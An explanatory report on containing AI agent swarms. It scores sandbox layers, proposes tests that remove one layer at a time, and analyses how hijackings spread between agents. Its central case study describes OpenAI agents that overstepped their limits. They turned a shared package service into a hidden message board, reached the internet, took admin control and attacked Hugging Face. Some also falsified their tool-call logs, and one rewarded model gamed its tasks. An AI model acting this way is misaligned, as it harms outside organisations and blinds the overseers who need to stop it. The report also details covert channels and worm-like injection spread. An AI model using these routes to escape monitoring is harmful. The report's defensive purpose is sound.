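georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, first published in March 2026, gives each sandbox a strength score from 0 to 4 in seven layers. These layers differ somewhat from the ones in this report's example: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. The project's scoring rules, in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, define the scale as follows.

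| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Unrestricted network access |
| 1 | A measure that the program can avoid, or one with an escape hatch | Proxy settings that a program can ignore |
| 2 | Separate software that an operator can reconfigure | An ordinary container |
| 3 | The kernel, with rules nobody can loosen during the session | Landlock |
| 4 | Hardware, or the absence of the thing to protect | A microVM, or a sandbox with no network device |

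A separate score from 0 to 3 describes how finely a user can adjust each control. The taxonomy also sets thresholds for seven threats. For example, a product fully addresses data theft only if it scores at least 2 for files, network and credentials. This threshold helps readers spot a common arrangement that georgebuilds calls a false sense of security, in which a strong virtual machine has open network access and holds raw credentials.

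The taxonomy scores two products together by taking the higher of their scores in each layer. One of georgebuilds' examples combines Claude Code with nono, another local sandbox.

| Layer | Claude Code | nono | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute isolation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Resource limits | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Files | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Network | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Credentials | 1 | 3 | 3 |
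| Control over actions | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Logging | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The combined scores are the same as nono's alone. They show gaps in coverage, such as the missing resource limits, but they don't rise when there is a backup or fall when there is a shared kernel. The scoring rules also let one proxy earn points in four layers if it filters traffic, protects credentials, controls actions and keeps logs, even though a single fault could remove all four.

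Taking the higher score also assumes that each product stays as strong when combined with the others. Anthropic says that Claude Code's Linux sandbox can't start normally inside some containers, and that the setting that lets it start there weakens it considerably. If a team replaces Claude Code's proxy with its own, Claude Code's domain limits stop applying to traffic through the new proxy.

The scores may not reflect the protection users get from the configuration they run. The rules cap a layer with an escape hatch at 1, yet Claude Code gets 3 for files and network despite its retries outside the sandbox. This is probably because the scores are based on the best configuration a product offers, and users can turn retries off. Course slides from UT Austin also show how much configuration matters, using two Docker commands. One contains little because it gives the container the host's whole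 disk and access to Docker itself, while the other contains much more by removing the network and limiting memory.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, identifies two other omissions. The taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as a kill switch or replacing credentials. Its logging score measures whether records exist and how well they resist tampering, but not how quickly a person learns of a problem. The column also notes that nearly all the product scores are based on documentation rather than hands-on tests.

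The taxonomy leaves out prompt injection on the grounds that it is a cause of harmful behaviour rather than a type of harm. This is sensible for comparing sandboxes, but a swarm can then score well even if its workers pass one another results containing injected instructions. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) adopts the seven layers but broadens credentials to data protection and adds monitoring to the last layer. He prefers several nested sandboxes with monitoring throughout. The hard part is then processing millions of early warning signs quickly enough to act on them.

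### Switching off one layer at a time

A team can test whether its layers back each other up by removing them one at a time. For example, it can put a fake secret in the developer's home directory and write a small program that tries to read it and send it to the team's own test server. A file rule and an egress allowlist should each prevent the leak on its own.

| File rule | Egress allowlist | Expected result |
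| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | The secret arrives |
| On | Off | The program cannot read the secret |
| Off | On | The program reads the secret but cannot send it |
| On | On | The program cannot read the secret |

If the secret doesn't arrive with both layers off, the test is faulty and the other results mean little. With both on, the file rule stops the program before it tries the network, so a broken allowlist would go unnoticed. Only the runs with one layer off show whether each layer works alone. Red Hat's three pods followed much the same plan, but every pod had at least one sandbox.

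Seven layers can be tested with nine runs for each harm: one with every layer on, one with every layer off, and seven with a single layer off. Testing every combination would take 128 runs. The team can skip any layer that has no effect on the harm being tested. It should use a disposable machine and fake data, because some runs are meant to let the harm happen.

The test program should act as though the model has already obeyed the attacker, because if the model refuses, the team learns nothing about the sandbox. The program also has to run inside the sandbox. Anthropic advises users to check Claude Code's sandbox by asking Claude to run the test commands, because commands that users type themselves usually run outside it. If Claude asks to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, the user should decline, because the retry wouldn't test the sandbox.

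It helps to record which layer stopped each attempt. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* documents four layers for Claude Code so that users can trace an unexpected refusal or permission to the layer responsible. The taxonomy project offers a program that tests all seven of its layers from inside a sandbox. The results are better evidence than scores based on documentation, but the program can't detect monitoring outside the sandbox and sometimes mistakes a virtual machine for an unprotected computer.

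CoSAI recommends such checks before every agent run because "Security controls need unit tests", like other software. It also recommends that blocked attempts raise an alert. Anthropic says it discovered that its models had attacked outside organisations only when it reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs, and that the organisations had not noticed either. A removal test should therefore check both that the attack fails and that someone receives a warning.

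Removing layers one at a time can miss a fault they share, because the shared component keeps working throughout, so the team should also break shared components deliberately. It can stop the proxy and check that traffic stops too, remove a package the sandbox needs and check that the workers don't start, and give the test program a worker's token to see which systems accept it. If stopping the proxy both opens the network and exposes the real credentials, those two protections depend on the proxy and should be counted as one layer.

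## What happened when isolated agents at OpenAI found a shared service?

Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI got around several layers of containment through one shared service, JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI ran Artifactory inside its research network so that agents could install software packages without direct internet access. Agents that were meant to work alone used it to exchange messages and later to reach the internet. In July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

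Most of what is known comes from OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and written reasoning.

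### One container for each run, and one package service for all

OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container, with tools such as a shell and a package installer. It controlled network access separately, so taking over a container did not by itself give an agent internet access. Some runs had no web access, while others could read pages through a controlled cache. Some agents had a tool for delegating work, but most were meant to be isolated from one another.

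The containers fetched software from Artifactory instead of public registries. This setup is much like the eight workers' allowlist, whose only entry is a package registry. But Artifactory had its own internet connection for downloading packages, agents could write to it, and many runs shared a credential for it. Permission to contact Artifactory therefore gave agents more than packages, just as Cowork's allowlist permitted more than its designers intended.

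The evaluation behind the July attack was ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do without them. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

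### How a request for a file became a message board

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day, other agents began to find notes like this one and add their own.

The agents used the credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so they didn't have to break into anything. OpenAI calls it a reader credential in its timeline, but it also let the agents leave files that others could read. This was a failure of least privilege, because installing packages doesn't require permission to leave files.

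By 26 May, agents had found, partly using information on the board, a flaw that let them make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them. The network limits on the containers still worked, but they did not cover Artifactory. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw and the shared credential to gain administrator access.

### When could OpenAI have stopped it?

| Date | What happened | What remained open |
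| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The board stayed in use |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had administrator access, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials | Incident leaders did not know how significant the board was |
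| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed with a rebuilt Artifactory | Agents could still write to it, and it still had internet access |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new board | No alert led OpenAI to act until 19 July |
| 19–20 July | Responders began stopping runs on the 19th and took wider containment measures on the 20th | The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier |

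OpenAI had noticed the board at least twice before the July outage. But OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident were not aware of the board or its significance. OpenAI lacked a rule that made unauthorised contact between agents a reason to stop a run and tell the people in charge. A better detector would not have solved this problem, because people had already seen the activity.

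The repairs of 5 and 6 July dealt with the routes that responders knew about. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. Rebuilding Artifactory also erased the board. But agents regained internet access a few minutes after midnight on 8 July, and that afternoon they had a new board.

This time they wrote their messages as folder names. Wijk and colleagues explain that agents could do this with only the permissions needed to install packages, so removing the old credential had not stopped them from writing. Erasing the messages also did not undo what the model had learned. The research model behind most of the activity had trained during the weeks the first board existed, and OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to that model.

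### How many agents took part?

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so probably at most about 6% of them used the board. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

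Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

This was model misbehaviour rather than prompt injection, because no outsider planted an instruction. Many agents had impossible tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags from public information, but after reading the ExploitGym paper they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report gives more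 weight to the search for ready-made solutions.

OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check. The agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing.

Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server instances and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of servers. Between 13 and 19 July, they also gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

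The counts are approximate. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model made errors, some of which they caught only later. It had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They estimate that their transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

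OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public details from the text, although the investigators say it removed nothing important without a note. I would trust the number of messages more than the account of why agents joined, because the count comes from a copy of the board, while the account relies on excerpts an AI model helped select.

### What each layer did

| Layer | State during the July evaluations | Effect |
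| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate containers | Present, then bypassed | Agents exchanged messages without leaving them, and some later took over the machine underneath |
| Network limits | Present, then bypassed | They blocked direct internet access, but not requests that Artifactory made for the agents |
| Credential limits | Tightened on 5–6 July | Agents could still write without the old shared credential |
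| Filters on hacking requests | Switched off for the test | None |
| Automated review of actions, production system prompt | Absent | None |
| Quarantine of messages between agents | None described by OpenAI | Agents acted on one another's requests |
| Budgets | Present, but very large for some agents | Some agents ran for days |
| Security monitoring | Present | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
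| Monitoring of models' reasoning | Focused on internal coding, not research runs | No reported alert |
| Shutdown by responders | Available | Used on ExploitGym runs from 19 July |

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt. The agent then went through Artifactory. This was a common-cause failure, because the container and the network limits both left open a path to the same service.

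OpenAI let some agents do far more reasoning than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability. The agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to join the board. Banning agents from starting new ones would have done little, because they recruited agents that OpenAI had already launched. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

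The two accounts seem to disagree about the logs. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had falsified part of its tool-call record. All the cases they found were small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both can be true if they refer to different logs or runs, but neither account explains the difference.

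The biggest interruption before 19 July came at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but don't know which one. Activity fell sharply afterwards, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

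The deliberate shutdown took longer. The 19 July alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that every run of the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running.

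### What did OpenAI change?

OpenAI first removed Artifactory from this research environment and required a microVM for every run there. High-risk runs may no longer reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached service that some jobs need. OpenAI is also adding separate network controls at the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, and preventing workloads from changing their own network limits. These changes address the July failure well, provided that agents can't use the cached service as they used Artifactory. In May, agents had already used OpenAI's earlier web cache to write to Hugging Face.

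OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation runs, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers, and on clearer rules about who may stop a run.

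The pause rule may be the most useful change. It would have required the responders on 27 June to pause the run unless they could show that the alert was a false positive. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an earlier page helps only if someone then stops the run in time, which didn't happen in June.

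OpenAI also plans to change how it trains models, for example by penalising unsafe behaviour more consistently and teaching models to be wary of unverified messages from other agents. These changes could make another incident less likely, but they don't limit the damage if one happens.

### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI gives three pieces of evidence for its claim that its production safeguards would have flagged the activity.

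First, its filters would have flagged the models' high-risk responses in ExploitGym. That is weak evidence, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack software. A filter that flags hacking would probably flag much of the authorised work too, which would have prevented OpenAI from running the evaluation.

Second, OpenAI built a new test of how often models compromise infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. With a production harness and system prompt, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its former level. (OpenAI describes this as the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and the Codex harness in another.) This result is more encouraging, but the experiments are preliminary. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of 700 attacking agents, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

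The third and most relevant piece of evidence is OpenAI's test of its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls. OpenAI ran the system on a set of recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI does not report how many harmless actions the system would also have flagged. The agents in the recorded runs also had no reviewer to get around.

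Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their agreed scope. They guess that the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but OpenAI doesn't say that CrowdStrike tested the production safeguards, so the claim still rests on OpenAI's own experiments.

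### Other incidents in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A single agent can cause such a breach if a set-up mistake gives it access to real systems, so the case provides little evidence about swarms unless records show the agents were in contact. The failure also appears simpler than OpenAI's, because checking the environment before the run might have prevented it.

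The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs in its own cyber testing. Citing AISI's incident report, Wijk and colleagues say that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so at least some of those agents apparently did not act alone. AISI's rate can't be compared directly with the results from OpenAI's 1,200 agents, because the tasks and the definitions of misconduct differ.

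By mid-October, Fortune had counted more than 100 incidents across the industry in which agents left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including US government sites. The figure is second-hand, from *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* on the Romanian business site Financiarul, and does not show how serious each incident was. OpenAI has since cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns and announced a pause in training its most advanced systems.

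Financiarul also reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors analysed the July test. An agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat couldn't lower its mark. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

A separate Anthropic experiment gives that explanation some support. Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes in its tasks, and the model became more likely to break rules in new simulations. In one cyber exercise, it reportedly attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers. Scoring that doesn't reward loopholes could therefore reduce the number of agents that look for a way out of isolation, but it would not have stopped the OpenAI agents from writing to Artifactory.

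## When does a swarm widen the blast radius of a single agent?

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but that number alone does not show that a swarm is more dangerous than one agent. A single agent with the same network access and credentials might have done much of the same damage, given enough time. As before, the fair comparison is with one agent that does all eight jobs, and that agent would also need all of the workers' permissions.

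### A graph of what each agent can reach

A simple drawing is enough to compare reach. It has a point for each agent, file, service and credential, and an arrow from one point to another if the first can change or direct the second. Worker 3 has an arrow to each file it can edit, and each of those files has an arrow to every agent that reads it, because text in a file can direct an agent. The orchestrator has an arrow to every worker, and each credential has an arrow to every service that accepts it.

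An agent's blast radius is everything reachable by following the arrows out from it, over any number of steps. This includes files the agent can only read, since it could leak them, but the path stops at those files. An agent that can read a credential can also use it, so that path continues to the services behind the credential.

Following the arrows can reveal paths that don't appear in any one agent's permissions. Worker 3 can write a commit message, which the orchestrator reads. The orchestrator can merge branches, and a release server builds whatever is on the main branch and ships it to customers. Worker 3 has no publishing tool or deployment credential, yet five arrows connect it to the customers. In Zou and colleagues' scenario, a poisoned code review reaches the deploying agent similarly, through a memory store.

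Each arrow also needs a label for what it permits. CoSAI describes an agent whose permissions specified which service address it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. An arrow marked only "reservations" would have hidden that gap. CoSAI also wants delegated authority to narrow at every hop. The orchestrator's instructions to its workers can follow that rule, but worker 3 sends its summary the other way, to an agent with broader permissions.

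### Eight separated workers against one agent

The graph shows how far damage could spread, but not how likely it is. Suppose each untrusted document has a 0.1% chance of hijacking the agent that reads it, and that the documents are independent. The rate is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. The formula for repeated attempts then gives

- single agent, 800 documents: 1 − 0.999^800 ≈ 55%
- each worker, 100 documents: 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

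A hijacked single agent exposes everything, so the average share exposed equals its chance of being hijacked, 55%. If the eight workers in a swarm are fully separated, each can reach one eighth of the total, and each has a 9.5% chance of being hijacked, the average for the swarm is 8 × 9.5% × 1/8, or 9.5%.

The swarm reads the same 800 documents, so the chance that at least one worker obeys an attacker is still 55%. Separation makes the incidents smaller, so that each exposes about 17% of the total on average.

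If the workers share a channel that always spreads a hijacking to all of them, the swarm again has a 55% chance of losing everything. Most real arrangements fall between this and complete isolation. For example, each hijacked worker might send one hostile summary to an orchestrator that has access to everything and sometimes obeys it.

| Arrangement | Average share exposed |
| --- | --- |
| One agent with all the permissions | 55% |
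| Eight separated workers | 9.5% |
| Orchestrator obeys one hostile summary in ten | 15% |
| Orchestrator obeys one in four | 24% |
| Orchestrator obeys half | 36% |
| Orchestrator obeys all of them | 55% |

The assumption that each worker reaches only an eighth of the valuable data is optimistic here, because eight workers fixing bugs in one repository can probably all read the same source code. If half of the valuable data is open to every worker and the rest is divided among them, the average share exposed rises from 9.5% to 32%, even without any channel between the workers.

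Separating the workers doesn't help protect a secret that they can all read. If all eight can open the deployment credential, an attacker needs to hijack only one of them, and the chance of that is 55%, the same as for the single agent. If only worker 3 can read it, the chance falls to 9.5%.

The benefit comes from dividing permissions and context, so a team can get it without a swarm. A single agent could fix the bugs one after another, with a fresh container, an empty context and a new token each time. It would have the same 9.5% average exposure as the separated workers, but would take longer.

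### When the attacks are not independent

Treating 800 documents as 800 separate chances is unrealistic. A stranger who finds a text that works can paste it into all eight bug reports, and if the workers run on the same model, a text that fools one will probably fool the others.

In the extreme case, each worker still has a 9.5% chance of being hijacked, but either all eight are hijacked or none are. The average share exposed by the swarm stays at 9.5%, because correlation does not change this average. But the team now loses everything 9.5% of the time, instead of losing a small part more than half the time.

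The single agent's result changes more because attacks in its eight batches of documents also succeed or fail together. Its chance of being hijacked drops from 55% to 9.5%, and the swarm's advantage disappears. An attacker who copies a working attack text into every report would probably also raise each worker's chance of being hijacked well above 9.5%. Using different models for different workers might reduce the correlation.

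### How a swarm can do worse than one agent

In the arithmetic above, the swarm at worst matches the single agent. To do worse, it has to differ in some other way.

A swarm might do more work than a single agent would. People often start one because extra workers are easy to add, and each worker may reread the same library documentation or follow more links. If the eight workers read 1,600 documents between them instead of 800, the chance of at least one hijacking rises from 55% to 80%.

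Extra attempts can also make up for a low success rate. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm that used a language model to break into computers on a closed test network. According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026), individual attempts succeeded 44% of the time, but the worm spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines in each seven-day run because its copies worked in parallel. The worm spread by attacking vulnerable machines, not by persuading other agents, so it is evidence about the effect of many attempts but not about messages between workers.

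A swarm can also do more damage before anyone intervenes because it works faster. Suppose the eight bug fixes take a single agent eight hours and the swarm one hour. A reviewer who checks after 30 minutes finds the single agent one sixteenth of the way through the work and the swarm halfway through. Anthropic notes that experienced users of Claude Code often let it run and interrupt when it goes off track, and expects this to work much less well with several agents. Speed matters less in a separated swarm with one hijacked worker, since that worker acts no faster than a single agent would.

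Agents can also share discoveries. If worker 3 finds a way past the network limits, the graph gains one arrow, or eight if worker 3 can tell the others. A single agent would also remember its own discoveries, at least until its context filled up. But Wijk and colleagues found that some of the agents on the message board at OpenAI ran experiments to get information for the group, even though this risked failing their own tasks. A single agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do that.

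Groups can also be more capable. In *When LLMs Team Up* (2026), a group of agents built on GPT-5 solved more security puzzles than a single agent, with success rates 28 to 40 percentage points higher in several categories. Reverse-engineering puzzles took 23–30 minutes instead of 54–65. The study attributes much of the gain to an agent that criticized the others' plans, which helped the group abandon those that weren't working. Some of the gain may come from the group using more compute. A hijacked swarm may therefore be able to carry out attacks that a single agent with the same permissions could not.

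### The channels between the eight workers

The exposure figures depend on which channels exist, and there are usually more than the obvious ones. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson studied how a program that handles a customer's data might leak it to the program's owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three classes, which also work well for listing the ways workers can reach one another.

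| Class | Meaning | Examples among the eight workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage | One program writes something that another can read, immediately or later | Commits and settings in the shared .git directory, temporary folders, saved memory, a package service that accepts uploads |
| Legitimate | The job itself needs the channel | Summaries, instructions from the orchestrator, patches, comments on bug reports |
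| Covert | Nobody intended the effect to carry information | Load on a shared machine, the time a test takes, the moment a worker finishes |

Storage channels are the easiest to close, for example with separate clones and private temporary folders, but they are also easy to miss. Artifactory is one such channel. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's agents could see one another's package downloads there before any of them tried to communicate.

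Legitimate channels have to stay open, so a team can only restrict what passes through them. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) put three agents into separate gVisor sandboxes and connected them through a chat server in its own sandbox. This protects the host from each agent and from the server. But the agents are meant to read one another's messages, and sandboxing the server doesn't restrict the instructions those messages contain.

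Covert channels are less of a concern for spreading a hijacking, because the receiver has to be listening. A worker that is fixing a bug does not look for instructions in the processor load. Covert channels matter more when two workers are already cooperating, or when one is trying to leak a secret. Even a channel that carries one bit per second can leak a 256-bit key in just over four minutes.

Lampson also gave the rule that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the second program must be confined too. OpenAI in effect broke this rule when it left Artifactory outside its network limits.

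He doubted that anyone could find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. So the table can help start a search for channels, but it can't prove that workers are separate.

### Matthew Green's worm argument

If agents can leave one another instructions, a hijacking might keep spreading without further help from the attacker. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the OpenAI incident demonstrated what this would take. In the passage that Willison quotes, he says a worm has two halves: a payload that hijacks an agent, and an agent that carries the payload to the next one.

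OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they found a shared package cache where they could leave instructions, and those instructions changed what other agents did. Ordinary personal assistants have better channels, including email, Slack and shared documents. If they can also pass on instructions that other assistants follow, a worm could spread among them, and sandboxing each assistant would not stop it because the sandboxes let the messages out.

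Green also cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment group that models will propagate self-replicating prompt injections, though he says nobody has seen one in the wild. Lemmer-Webber (2026) made a similar prediction in March in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, after an attacker compromised the package for Cline, a coding agent, so that it installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 users' machines. Lemmer-Webber acknowledged that this was not yet a worm, since the installed agents did not spread the attack themselves. Green's post came almost seven months later, so the forecast may have been too early, or the first worms may have gone unnoticed.

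Several objections predate Green's post but apply to it. One is that OpenAI's sandboxes were weak. In a July comment that Willison also quotes, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek said that an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable tools could have escaped and attacked most networks. This is a good reason not to treat the escape as proof of a new level of skill. But it does little to answer Green, because a worm that needs only an old, freely available model would be easier to build.

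*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that securing agents is not a solved problem and needs more investment as they improve. This argument is persuasive for a company that controls all its agents, since such a company could have closed the package cache. But Green's personal assistants belong to different people, and no single administrator can close the channels between them.

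A stronger objection is that OpenAI's agents were unusually likely to follow the notes they read. Many had impossible versions of the same kind of task and were already looking for a way to fool the scorer, which a note on the board offered to help with. An assistant booking its owner's flight has no such reason to follow a stranger's note, so a worm would have to overcome each new assistant's resistance to injection. The incident is good evidence that isolated agents can find a channel and act on what they read there, but much weaker evidence that a hostile message could hijack one agent after another when their tasks give them no reason to follow it.

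### How far hijackings spread in tests

Experiments have tested that second claim directly. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes two early ones from 2024. In Prompt Infection, a hijacked agent copied the malicious prompt to connected agents. In Agent Smith, the attack spread through images and the agents' memories.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how an infection spreads through material that agents share as part of their work. Each simulated group started with three infected agents. With two of the models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the infection reached nearly every agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, some agents at the edge of the group stayed uninfected in every simulation. Agents infected early passed the infection to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, and this average fell below one as uninfected agents ran out.

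About 53% of infected agents infected no others, while the 20% that spread the infection most caused 69% of the transmissions. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the agent whose output was read by the most other agents in its run. In the eight-worker example, that agent is the orchestrator, so a check on its output would probably prevent more transmissions than the same check on one worker.

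The payload also tended to lose its ability to spread. Agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro often kept the attacker's goal but reworded the instruction to pass it on, so 98% took up the goal at one stage but only 71% carried the full infection. An agent that has only taken up the goal can still do harm, but its reworded instruction may not spread the attack to other agents.

The figure was lower in *Mind Viruses* (2026), where agents had a more limited channel. They met only in pairs and lost their chat history between sessions, but kept files. An agent counted as infected if its files contained both the idea and instructions likely to make the agent spread it again. In one example, about 16% of agents became infected at the third hop. At that rate, each infected agent would have to meet at least seven new agents for the idea to keep spreading.

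*AgentWorm* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a model of larger networks. It multiplies the number of agents that each agent contacts in a cycle by the chance that an attempt succeeds, and treats a result above 1 as a self-sustaining outbreak. If each of the eight workers contacts the other seven in a cycle, an outbreak sustains itself when the success rate is above 1/7, or about 14%.

This threshold fits workers that last only one cycle. *AgentWorm* assumes that people clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an infection lasts about 20 cycles on average and has many chances to spread. Under the model's equations, it persists if contacts × success rate exceeds about 0.053. With seven contacts, a success rate of 0.75% is enough. Ending each worker after its job raises the success rate an attacker needs roughly nineteenfold, provided no infected file or memory outlives the worker. The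 model treats all agents as alike and suits large networks better than a group of eight, so these thresholds are only a guide.

The layout of the connections between agents also affects how far errors spread. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) studied false claims rather than hijackings. When the agents formed a ring, each false claim led to an average of 0.86 more, so errors died out. When the same agents were in a network where a few of them had most of the connections, the average was 1.21, so errors grew.

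### Single agents and groups given the same task

Unlike the spread experiments, *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compares a swarm with a single agent. It keeps the user's task, the model, the tools and the browser the same and changes only the number of agents. One of its attacks used a web page to make agents hand a task back and forth until the system stopped making progress. The attack had no effect on single agents, which have no other agent to hand the task to. Against groups, it succeeded 80% of the time on average with three of the four models, while the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected it in 92% of cases.

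A loop like that wastes money and time, and a shared budget limits the damage. Malla and Siby's other two attacks tried to steal a password and a session token, which would be more serious. The results of those attacks depended mainly on the model, although for each attack at least one combination of model and settings left the group much more vulnerable than the single agent. Malla and Siby suggest that partial context is one cause. A worker that sees only a fragment of the task finds it harder to check whether a web address is the one the user asked for.

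The same weakness appears when the user is the attacker. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests harmful requests on a single agent and on groups of agents with different structures. The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o, an older model.

| Structure | Harmful browser tasks completed | Ordinary browser tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed |
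| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 10% | 93% | 9% |
| Orchestrator directing one worker step by step | 3% | 93% | 25% |
| Orchestrator with two specialists | 38% | 95% | 26% |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 31% | 98% | 18% |

The single agent often refused because it could see the whole request. When an orchestrator split the same request into clicks and form entries, each step looked harmless to the specialist that carried it out. Most of the groups were less safe than the single agent. Directing one worker step by step was the safest structure for browsing but among the worst for coding, so a team can't choose a structure from a general ranking and has to test its own.

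These comparisons mostly measure how often an attack succeeds, but exposure also depends on how much a hijacked agent can reach. A group that falls for twice as many attacks could still be safer if each hijacked worker reaches an eighth as much. For the eight workers, if smaller context raised each one's chance of being hijacked from 9.5% to 19%, the average share exposed would be 19%, still less than the single agent's 55%.

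### Tracing a harmless marker

A team can check its own swarm for unexpected channels by planting a marker and seeing where it turns up. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) used a meaningless random codeword to trace how text spread among five agents arranged in a star, a chain or a fully connected group. Anthropic's marker in the Slack discussion of its phishing prompt served a similar purpose.

For the eight workers, the test could go like this:

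1. Draw the reach graph from the actual settings, including every shared folder, service, saved approval and memory file. Mark which agents should be able to receive text from worker 3.
2. Add a random codeword to worker 3's bug report on a disposable copy of the project. Present it as an ordinary detail, such as the name of the computer that crashed, so that an honest summary might include it. Use different codewords for the other workers.
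3. Run the swarm on its normal task. Then search the other agents' transcripts, commits, temporary folders, memory files and network logs for the codeword.
4. Compare each place where it appears with the graph. If it appears somewhere unexpected, find the missing arrow and add it.
5. Close the channels that the job doesn't need and restrict the others. Then repeat the test with new codewords, because old ones may remain in caches or memory.

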